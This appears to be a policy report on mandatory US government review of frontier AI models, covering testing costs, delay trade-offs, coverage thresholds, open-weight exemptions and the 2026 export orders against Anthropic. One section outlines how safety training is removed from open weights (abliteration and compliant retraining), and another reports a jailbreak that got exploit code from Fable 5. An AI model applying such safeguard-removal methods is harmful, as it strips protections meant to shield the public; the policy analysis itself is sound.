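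AISI reports funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has perhaps 30, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of employee. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, had planned to give AISI £60 million a year until 2030, but in October the government announced a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

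More money would not immediately produce more testers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI also keeps losing its directors. The White House removed one in April after four days, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that his successor resigned in July after three months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

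The workload would depend on how many models the law covered and how long each review took. At the pace Chilson described, developers release about 24 frontier models a year. Suppose each review occupies 12 technical staff. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads.

| Length of each review | Reviews under way at once | Technical staff needed | Staff cost per year |
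|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | 24 | $8.4 million |
| 60 days | 4 | 48 | $16.8 million |
| 90 days | 6 | 72 | $25.2 million |

The team of 12 is a guess, and the figures are averages. Developers often release models within days of each other, so an agency staffed for an average month would fall behind in a busy one. The shortest review may still be long enough to find serious faults. AISI's testers recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Fixing faults and retesting takes longer, as OpenAI and AISI found with the biological safeguards in 2025.

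Running tests is also only part of CAISI's work. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic tests and write baseline standards without many of its secondary tasks, and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The larger sum includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and following the field. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte, who sponsors that bill, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

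With the funding now on offer, CAISI could probably examine every frontier model briefly but would have little left to build better tests. Even $84 million would provide $3.5 million for each of 24 models, far less than a developer spends on training one.

### The price of a month's delay

Delay could cost far more. In June, while the administration was restricting models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said its actions had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would soon hurt companies' finances. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports his remarks, citing Politico.

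Delaying a model's release can also hurt users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. If a stronger closed model could help defenders respond faster, keeping it from them for a month would leave them more exposed to attackers who already had a free model. The June order gives trusted partners early access, which reduces that exposure but doesn't remove it.

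An example with assumed figures shows how to weigh these losses against the harm that review prevents. Suppose that a 30-day hold costs developers and users $10 million a day, or $300 million in all. Suppose also that a proportion *p* of releases would each cause $10 billion of harm, and that review would stop 80% of those releases. Reviewing a release then prevents an average of *p* × 0.8 × $10 billion of harm, which exceeds the cost of the hold if *p* is above $300 million / $8 billion, or 3.75%.

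At 24 releases a year, that is nearly one $10 billion disaster every year. No disclosed AI incident has caused even a tenth of that damage, so the record to date would not justify holding every frontier model for 30 days. The case for a hold therefore depends on reviews costing less or future harms being larger. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of the hold | Harm prevented for each dangerous release | Share of releases that must be dangerous |
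|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $8 billion | 3.75% |
| Developer's own tests fill 20 of the 30 days | $100 million | $8 billion | 1.25% |
| Developer's own tests fill all 30 days, and the review costs $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $8 billion | 0.04% |
| Each day costs $50 million | $1.5 billion | $8 billion | 18.75% |
| Review stops 40% of dangerous releases | $300 million | $4 billion | 7.5% |
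| Each dangerous release does $1 billion of harm | $300 million | $800 million | 37.5% |
| Each dangerous release does $100 billion of harm | $300 million | $80 billion | 0.375% |

How long a mandatory review delays a release depends heavily on how much it overlaps with the developer's own tests. If the government tests a nearly finished version during the weeks the developer already spends on testing, only the days after the developer has finished count as delay. This is the best argument for Zuckerberg's proposal to share checkpoints, although testers would still have to confirm their main results on the final model.

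If a dangerous release did $100 billion of harm, the 30-day hold would be worth its cost even if only one release in 267 were dangerous, or about one every 11 years at the present pace. For a pandemic, $100 billion would be a low estimate. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers calculated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Someone who thinks there is even a small chance of an AI model helping to start a pandemic should therefore accept much more delay than someone who expects nothing worse than expensive hacking. There is little evidence about how likely such harms are, and much of the disagreement over mandatory review comes from different guesses about them.

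The $10 million a day figure is also uncertain. A developer with $60 billion a year in AI revenue takes in about $164 million a day, and it would keep most of that during a review because customers would go on using its older models. Some of the lost revenue would go to competitors, which is a loss to the developer but not to the country. False alarms would raise the break-even share, from 3.75% to about 4.1% if testers wrongly held 10% of safe models for a second month.

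If delay is anywhere near this expensive, keeping the testing agency small costs more than it saves. Raising CAISI's yearly appropriation from $10 million to $84 million would cost an extra $74 million, about as much as a week's delay to one model. The increase would pay for itself if it shortened the review of each of 24 models by about seven and a half hours.

### Faster and slower drug approval

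The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to trade speed against safety for decades. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on applications by set deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit on the harm was 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that companies submitted in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even if we compare the lowest benefit with the highest harm, faster approval saved 2.5 times as many years as were lost.

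The deadlines may themselves have caused harm. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. Such withdrawals are rare, so the data were consistent with anything from 1.3 to 27.8 times. FDA staff also disputed some of the figures. A 2012 analysis led by Carpenter again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

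Hiring reviewers is a better way to save time than only setting a deadline. Congress could fund them with fees, as it does at the FDA, where a company pays more than $4 million to submit a major new drug. A similar fee from 24 frontier models would cover IFP's full budget for CAISI. The deadline in Gottheimer's bill would put more pressure on reviewers than the FDA's does, because Meta could release its model if the NSA was late, while a drug stays off the market if the FDA is late.

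The life-years lost to drug delays exaggerate the likely cost of delaying AI models. A patient with an untreatable disease may die waiting for a drug, but most people waiting for a new AI model can use the previous one. The comparison with drugs also exaggerates how much a reviewer can find out. Drug trials show what happens to people who take the drug, whereas a hacking benchmark only suggests what attackers might do with a model. A dangerous model can also harm people who have never used it, while a dangerous drug mainly harms its users.

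### When the manufacturer does the checking

Governments can save public money by letting companies check their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft by authorising some of a manufacturer's employees to certify designs on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing.

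The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault, when Boeing had assumed pilots would need four. In a 2016 company survey cited in the report, 39% of the employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

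The FAA also missed a chance to act after the first crash. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. Countries around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, with the American grounding lasting 20 months. This cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so a more thorough review would have been much cheaper even for the company.

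All of this happened even though no airliner can carry passengers without FAA approval. The power to refuse approval is therefore of limited use to an agency that depends on the company for its facts. If the NSA began a review with Meta's own results, it would need enough staff to repeat the most important tests.

The comparison fails in other ways. The FAA knows what a safe flight looks like and has decades of accident data, while no one has a comparable standard for AI models. The MAX was dangerous because it malfunctioned, but an AI model can be dangerous because it does exactly what an attacker asks. The people who certified the MAX for the FAA were Boeing employees, so we can learn less from the case about outside auditors, although they also have reasons to please a client. The FAA could ground every 737 MAX, but a regulator could not recall an AI model that people had already copied.

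### Who can afford to be reviewed

A fixed cost burdens small firms most. Suppose each review costs a developer $5 million in fees and engineers' time. That is 0.0025% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, but 1% for a firm with revenue of $500 million and 25% for a start-up with $20 million. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would need to raise another $10 million to survive a 30-day wait.

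This is the core of Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic. In July, when officials were debating limits on Chinese models, he extended the charge to OpenAI, calling the two companies a "duopoly" that was trying to eliminate open-source competition, according to SAN. Both companies have asked Congress for binding rules. They already give CAISI their models, so a law would cost them less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing.

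The usual reply is that the rules can exempt small firms. California's main duties apply only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules only to those with more than $5 billion, so a start-up with little revenue would be exempt from both. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, however, relied on computing power alone, so a start-up that raised enough money for one enormous training run would have had to comply before it earned anything.

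An exemption helps developers of open models less, because they could lose customers if the government has not examined their work. According to Nolan, some were unsure whether they could submit a model under the August framework. CAISI could offer these firms voluntary reviews at public expense, though it would need more staff. Other people thought excluding open models would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles.

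None of this is a strong argument for exempting Meta from review. A law for developers without a CAISI agreement would currently fall mainly on Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, which can afford a review as easily as Google can. The companies that ask for such a law may well have selfish reasons, but that isn't evidence either way about whether it would make the public safer.

Large companies could also gain influence over the testers. There are few experts on frontier models who have never worked for a developer, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, the co-founder and chair of AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, and the company's value has since risen greatly. Congress could require American officials to sell such stakes too. It would also have to protect them from political pressure. ABC News reports that the administration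 recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear it could alter or mute their findings to please the industry.

### Whether a 30-day wait helps China

Sacks also argues that the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation while China is catching up, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Whether a month's delay matters depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, and estimates of that gap vary.

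*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the smallest recent estimate of the time gap, based on an index of general ability. The leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind the best public American models when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no Chinese open model had overtaken Kimi. Other estimates are longer. In hacking, AISI found in July that the best open-weight model trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten, and Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. For general ability, Epoch AI has found an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023, and never less than four.

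Some measures make the race look much closer. Stanford University's AI Index said this year that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A lead that small can still amount to months, since a developer may need that long to gain the last few points on a benchmark. The gap also varies by benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for so easily. The gap may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that it could reach nine months as Chinese firms lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models.

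If every American model came out 30 days later, the public gap would shrink by at most 30 days, from 93 days to 63 on Raschka's figures. It would shrink only once, because the time between models would stay the same. A 30-day wait would therefore not put China ahead on any of these estimates of the lag. A 60-day wait, however, would have left Kimi K3.1 Pro only four days behind at its release, so Sacks would have a much better argument against the longest review in Gottheimer's bill.

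Delaying American models might also delay Chinese ones, which would offset part of the lost time. Chinese developers are widely believed to train their models on the outputs of American ones, though several deny it, and they cannot do this with a model until it is released.

The danger is greater if a review slows research, as the August framework might by limiting employees' access. Suppose a company uses each model to build the next, needs 90 days for each step, and has to stop for 30 days each time. Each step would then take 120 days, and the company would complete three a year instead of four. Unlike a delay in sales, this loss would grow every year. Congress could avoid the loss by letting staff keep using the model during the review, but internal use also carries risks, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Allowing internal use under monitoring seems a reasonable compromise.

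China's progress also reduces what a review can achieve. If a Chinese developer publishes an equally dangerous model six months later, blocking the American one delays some of the harm without preventing it. If half the harm would happen anyway, the break-even share in the example doubles to 7.5%. The delay helps most against hacking, provided software companies use it to find and fix the flaws the model could exploit.

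## Which developers and models a duty should cover

A law requiring a review from every developer that has no agreement with CAISI would be too broad. Thousands of companies, universities and hobbyists train AI models, and most have no agreement because CAISI never asked them for one. Naming Meta in the statute would avoid that problem, but it would invite a constitutional challenge and wouldn't cover the next company to train a dangerous model. A law that covered only developers without agreements would also let Meta avoid the requirement by signing one and then submitting very little.

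The law has to define which developers or models it covers by something officials can measure, such as the computing power used in training, the cost of training, the developer's revenue or the model's abilities.

### Four ways to draw the line

The table compares two thresholds that are in force, one in a bill, and one from the administration's voluntary framework. The details of the AI Kill Switch Act come from the US House of Representatives, and those of the August framework come mainly from *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

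| | What it covers | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, plus any others the Commission judges equally risky | Misses efficient small models until the Commission notices them |
| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers whose total annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Misses efficient small models, and well-funded start-ups with little revenue |
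| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that took more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices, if the company offers them online and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year | Misses new models, free models and models that the developer only offers for download |
| August 2026 framework | Closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability on a benchmark | Officials must test a model to learn whether they should test it, and a model that is dangerous only in biology escapes |

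A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before starting it, so a law based on that count can require notice months before release. But the count doesn't reliably show what a model can do. Meta claims that Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick, its model of a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the computing, according to Fortune (2026). A threshold set just low enough to cover Maverick would have missed an equally capable successor. The law firm Cravath (2026) notes that a model's architecture and training methods can greatly raise or lower the count, and training on images and audio can raise it.

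Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, makes this worse if the law doesn't count the operations used to train the large model. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have covered any model distilled from a frontier model. To spare small firms, one version of the act applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total.

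As computing gets cheaper, developers can do more training without exceeding a limit set in dollars. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, which is above the limit in the AI Kill Switch Act. If the rent halved, the same training would cost $69 million and the bill would not cover the model.

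Revenue shows whether a company can afford a review, but it is a weak indicator of whether its model is dangerous. Legislators added a revenue test to SB 53, initially set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). California counts all of a company's revenue, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the AI technology itself. An expert interviewed by TechTarget expected few companies to reach that bill's threshold.

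If "technology" in the bill means a particular model, the bill would not cover new models at first, because they would have earned nothing the year before. In 2027 the government would decide whether the bill covers Muse Wonder Full based on less than three months of sales. Homeland Security could close some of these gaps, because it would have to update the definitions every year, taking account of models' capabilities and how developers release their weights.

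A test of hacking ability comes closer to measuring the danger, but a developer can't know how its model will score on a classified benchmark until the government runs the test. A developer in a voluntary system can ask the government, but if screening were mandatory, a company that wanted to avoid review could say it had no reason to think its model qualified.

The August framework's requirement of "state-of-the-art" ability is also a threshold that rises as the best models improve. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, without safeguards, might contribute substantially to a catastrophic cyberattack. Yet the model was far below the state of the art on CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark, where it scored 0.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 26%. A better trigger would be a fixed level of ability that officials raise only when defences improve.

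### Which of Meta's models each test would catch

Meta's revenue is far above California's threshold, so whether one of its models is covered there depends only on how many computing operations Meta used to train it. Meta did not disclose that number when it launched the first Muse Spark, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, and does not appear to have published it for later Muse models.

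Meta has published the size of Muse Spark Open, which allows a rough estimate of its training computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or small piece of data. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, of which only 42 billion are active at a time. Training would therefore reach 10²⁵ operations after about 40 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 400 trillion.

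Meta trained its two released Llama 4 models on roughly 20 to 40 trillion tokens, so Muse Spark Open probably exceeds the European threshold. But it may fall short of California's unless later stages of training added a lot of compute. If it fell short, California's duty to report on a new frontier model did not apply to it.

The table also includes two small models. Meta distilled the open-weight Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). Meta trained the closed Muse Ember, released in November, with help from Muse Wonder Full, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). "Undisclosed" means that Meta has not published the figure needed to determine whether a duty would cover the model.

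| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act | August 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full (closed) | Almost certainly covered | Almost certainly covered | Undisclosed revenue | Unclear, because the benchmark is classified |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) | Probably covered, operations undisclosed | Undisclosed operations | Undisclosed cost and revenue | Probably not covered |
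| Muse Spark Open (open-weight) | Probably covered, operations undisclosed | Undisclosed operations | Not covered if only other companies host it | Exempt |
| Muse Glimmer (open-weight) | Probably not covered | Almost certainly not covered | Almost certainly not covered | Exempt |
| Muse Ember (closed) | Probably not covered, operations undisclosed | Probably not covered, operations undisclosed | Probably not covered, cost undisclosed | Probably not covered |

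Too many of these answers depend on numbers that only Meta has. Congress could avoid this problem by basing the duty on the developer and testing models in two stages. Any company that spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI, or trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, would have to notify CAISI of every new general-purpose model, whatever its size. CAISI would test each model for three days and give a full 30-day review only to models that scored above a fixed threshold.

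If these companies released 60 models a year and 10 exceeded the score that triggers a full review, CAISI would need 180 days for three-day tests of all 60 and 300 days for 30-day reviews of the 10. Fully reviewing all 60 would take 1,800 days. A three-day test would miss some dangerous models, so the score should be low.

### How people remove the safeguards from open weights

Meta can't monitor the copies of Muse Spark Open that people download, so it has to rely on the safety training it gave the model beforehand.

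Anyone with the weights can undo that kind of training. One common method, abliteration, works because refusals depend largely on a single pattern in a model's internal activity. A user finds the pattern by comparing how the model processes harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights to suppress it. Users can also retrain the model on examples in which it complies. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* cites a study that put the cost of removing Llama 2's safety training at $200.

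Most users don't have to do this themselves. Hugging Face hosts models for download, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that thousands of versions there had no safeguards. Users had also made hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to perform malicious tasks and tested the result. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. This is the right kind of test for open-weight models because it measures what an attacker could get out of them.

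Comparing a new model with existing ones is less satisfactory because small increases in risk can compound. If each release gives attackers 10% more ability than the last, ten releases multiply their ability by about 2.6, even though none appears much more dangerous than the one before. Özcan and colleagues also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

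### Why the August framework leaves them out

Officials told companies about the exemption at the White House on 4 August. It covers Chinese open-weight models as well as American ones. Reuters named Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron among the exempt models, according to Samaa TV. The administration has not published its reasons, but the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that he also argued a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after it had gone through the process.

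*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) noted that open models also trailed the best closed ones. That would be a good reason to exempt weak models, but a capability threshold already does so. An exemption for open weights affects only models strong enough to meet that threshold. Amodei wants mandatory reviews for both open and closed models.

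Defenders of open-weight models say these models let people use and study AI without depending on a few companies. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Untangling AI Openness* gives the example of Llama 3.1, which performed about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston hospital. A hospital that runs such a model itself can keep its patients' data private. Independent researchers can also find faults that the developer missed. But Nobel and colleagues acknowledge that criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on an open model.

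Critics of licensing worry that it could in effect ban open release. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included monitoring and other duties after release that no developer of an open-weight model could have met. This is a strong objection to making a developer such as Meta monitor or shut down copies it doesn't control. It is a much weaker objection to a test that ends before the developer publishes the weights, because a model that passes can still be fully open.

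Open models can also help defenders. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence after the July break-in because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. A month's review would have delayed such help, but the case for quick release is weaker when defenders already have a good alternative.

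The availability of Chinese open models is the best argument against blocking an American one. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 85, according to Arab48. An attacker who wanted help with code could already download a better model. But Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools, which may matter more for an AI agent that carries out attacks. Officials can judge how much a model adds to the danger only if someone tests it, so the existence of Chinese models is a poor reason to skip the review, even though it is a reason to be cautious about blocking a release.

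### One company, both inside and outside

The exemption treats Meta differently depending on which model it releases. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The framework could therefore cover Muse Wonder Full, while Muse Spark Open is exempt however well it scores.

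Meta built Muse Spark Open on Muse Spark 1.2, Arab48 reports, citing SiliconANGLE. If Muse Spark 1.2, the closed version, had met the benchmark, Meta would have been invited under the framework to submit only that version, even though it could still withdraw it after release and could never recall the open one. This gap matters little while review is voluntary, because Meta can decline anyway. Under a mandatory system with the same gap, a developer could avoid review by publishing the weights, though it would give up some revenue.

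Congress would also need to define "open". Businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Meta before they can sell online access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. That condition would probably disqualify the model from Europe's open-source exemption even if it posed no systemic risk, because the exemption requires a genuinely free and open licence, as Constantin notes. Muse Glimmer probably qualifies because it has a standard permissive licence, Apache 2.0. For a safety review, though, the licence hardly matters, because an attacker will ignore it. The law should define "open" by whether outsiders can download the weights.

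### When someone else changes the model

Anyone can modify published weights and release the result under a new name. A Hugging Face user has republished Muse Glimmer as Optime-30B, with Meta's model card attached. Few people who do this would meet the revenue or spending tests in American proposals.

European rules would rarely apply to them either. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If training Muse Spark Open took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ to meet that threshold, and removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

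A duty to test can therefore realistically apply only to the original developer. Before publishing weights, the developer should have to test versions with the refusals removed and with the kinds of retraining an attacker could afford. Gottheimer's bill requires a new review after a substantial modification. That makes sense when Meta updates its own model, but it would be almost impossible to enforce against thousands of strangers who modify downloaded weights.

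Congress could still put some duties on the companies that distribute models. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) names seven services that offer online access to Muse Spark Open and four, including Hugging Face and Microsoft, that provide its weights. The law could require large hosts to take down a modified version that CAISI had found especially dangerous. That would make the version harder to find, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it. The government can also prosecute people who misuse a model, and in June the White House told the attorney general to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers.

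### Kimi K3.1 Pro and other foreign models

A US law could apply to any company that offers a model to Americans, wherever the company is based, as the EU's law does for models offered in the EU. This would work for foreign companies that want American customers or have assets in the United States. It would have much less influence on Moonshot if the company were content to publish its weights from China. Moonshot has already released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a fine could not remove the copies people have downloaded.

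CAISI can test such a model without the developer's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2. If CAISI found that Kimi was unusually good at attacking a particular kind of software, it could warn the companies that make and use that software. The warning would have to come within days to be useful, so CAISI should have staff ready to test major foreign releases as soon as they appear.

The government could also bar American cloud companies from offering Kimi until CAISI had tested it. This would inconvenience ordinary businesses and defenders like Hugging Face more than a capable attacker, who could run the model privately or use a host abroad. Requiring large hosts to watch for misuse and close abusive accounts would burden those users less, but it would also miss such an attacker.

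Export controls can make it harder for Moonshot to train a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times. Stricter enforcement could slow later models but would not affect K3.1 Pro itself.

Open-weight models from American developers also influence what developers abroad can build. Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome that. If a review had found that the model could give dangerous help with biological weapons, delaying its release would have kept that help from foreign developers as well as American users, at least until someone else published a similar model.

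## What the US government can compel now, and what needs a new law

The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market ten days after the June order disclaimed any power to license models. It used export control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technology going abroad. If existing laws like this one could also be used to require Meta to submit its models for review, Congress would have less reason to pass a new one.

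### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to selected security partners with fewer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

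On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

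The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts David Sacks's claim that the bypass made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic says it tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and that all of them could write the same code. If so, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the Commerce Department published no evidence of its own when it issued the order.

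The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give officials more early access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work, but by the end of the dispute the government had much of what a screening law would require.

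### Requests to OpenAI

The administration dealt with OpenAI more informally. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because the model's capabilities were similar to Mythos's.

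OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, but its executives could not explain how officials made their decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the company was complying with a request, not a binding order. OpenAI said the process should not become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). After further tests by CAISI, it released the model to everyone on 9 July.

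On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was also taking over decisions about which organisations get early use of powerful new models through Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes (cited in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A new government programme called Gold Eagle would have to approve each partner, according to Quartz (2026). The White House called participation voluntary, so it was not claiming a legal power to compel it. Officials have not announced an end to the arrangement, and in September they asked both companies to keep new models from Britain's testers until Americans had examined them.

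### Whether this is already licensing

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though none does so alone, because the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Other developers can treat what happened to Anthropic as a threat. Conner repeated the description in October in Lawfare, a national security law publication (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). His think tank is a progressive critic of Trump, but free-market advocates have similar worries. After the Anthropic order, the R Street Institute asked whether the government now had a kill switch to use whenever someone found a flaw in a model.

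The White House denies that it approves releases. When Mitchell reported that OpenAI had received a green light for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. But a source had told Axios in June that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

The administration is right in the strict sense that OpenAI would have broken no law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Meta released Muse Wonder Full and Muse Spark Open in October with no reported CAISI agreement and no reported penalty. Conner's description fits Anthropic and OpenAI better, since they had the models that were best at hacking and had seen or experienced what the government could do to a company that refused a request.

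This weakens one of the main arguments for voluntary review. Sacks wants companies to be free to refuse, but a company that fears an unexplained order is only partly free to do so. If officials will pressure companies that refuse, Congress's actual choice may be between informal compulsion and compulsion under published rules. The table compares the two.

| | Government action in summer 2026 | What a statute could require |
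|---|---|---|
| Notice | Anthropic had to comply immediately | A published threshold and timetable |
| Reasons | Lutnick's letter gave none | Written findings, with a classified annex if necessary |
| Equal treatment | Only Anthropic received an order, though it said rival models could do the same | The same tests for every model above the threshold |
| Appeal | No hearing before the order | A hearing and a quick court ruling |
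| Secrecy | Bloomberg obtained the letter, and the August framework is still unpublished | Public rules, with secret test questions |

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on the order. The act also makes such orders harder to challenge, because it exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to argue instead that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

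Informal pressure has some advantages for developers. It is usually temporary, and officials who misuse it may have to retreat when customers and the press complain. The Anthropic order lasted 18 days and OpenAI's preview 13, both shorter than a single 30-day review. A statute would bind every covered developer for years. It wouldn't by itself remove the older powers, so Meta could face both a formal review and an export order for the same model. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whichever law the government uses. Without such a provision, a screening law would add to informal compulsion instead of replacing it.

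### What export controls could do to Meta

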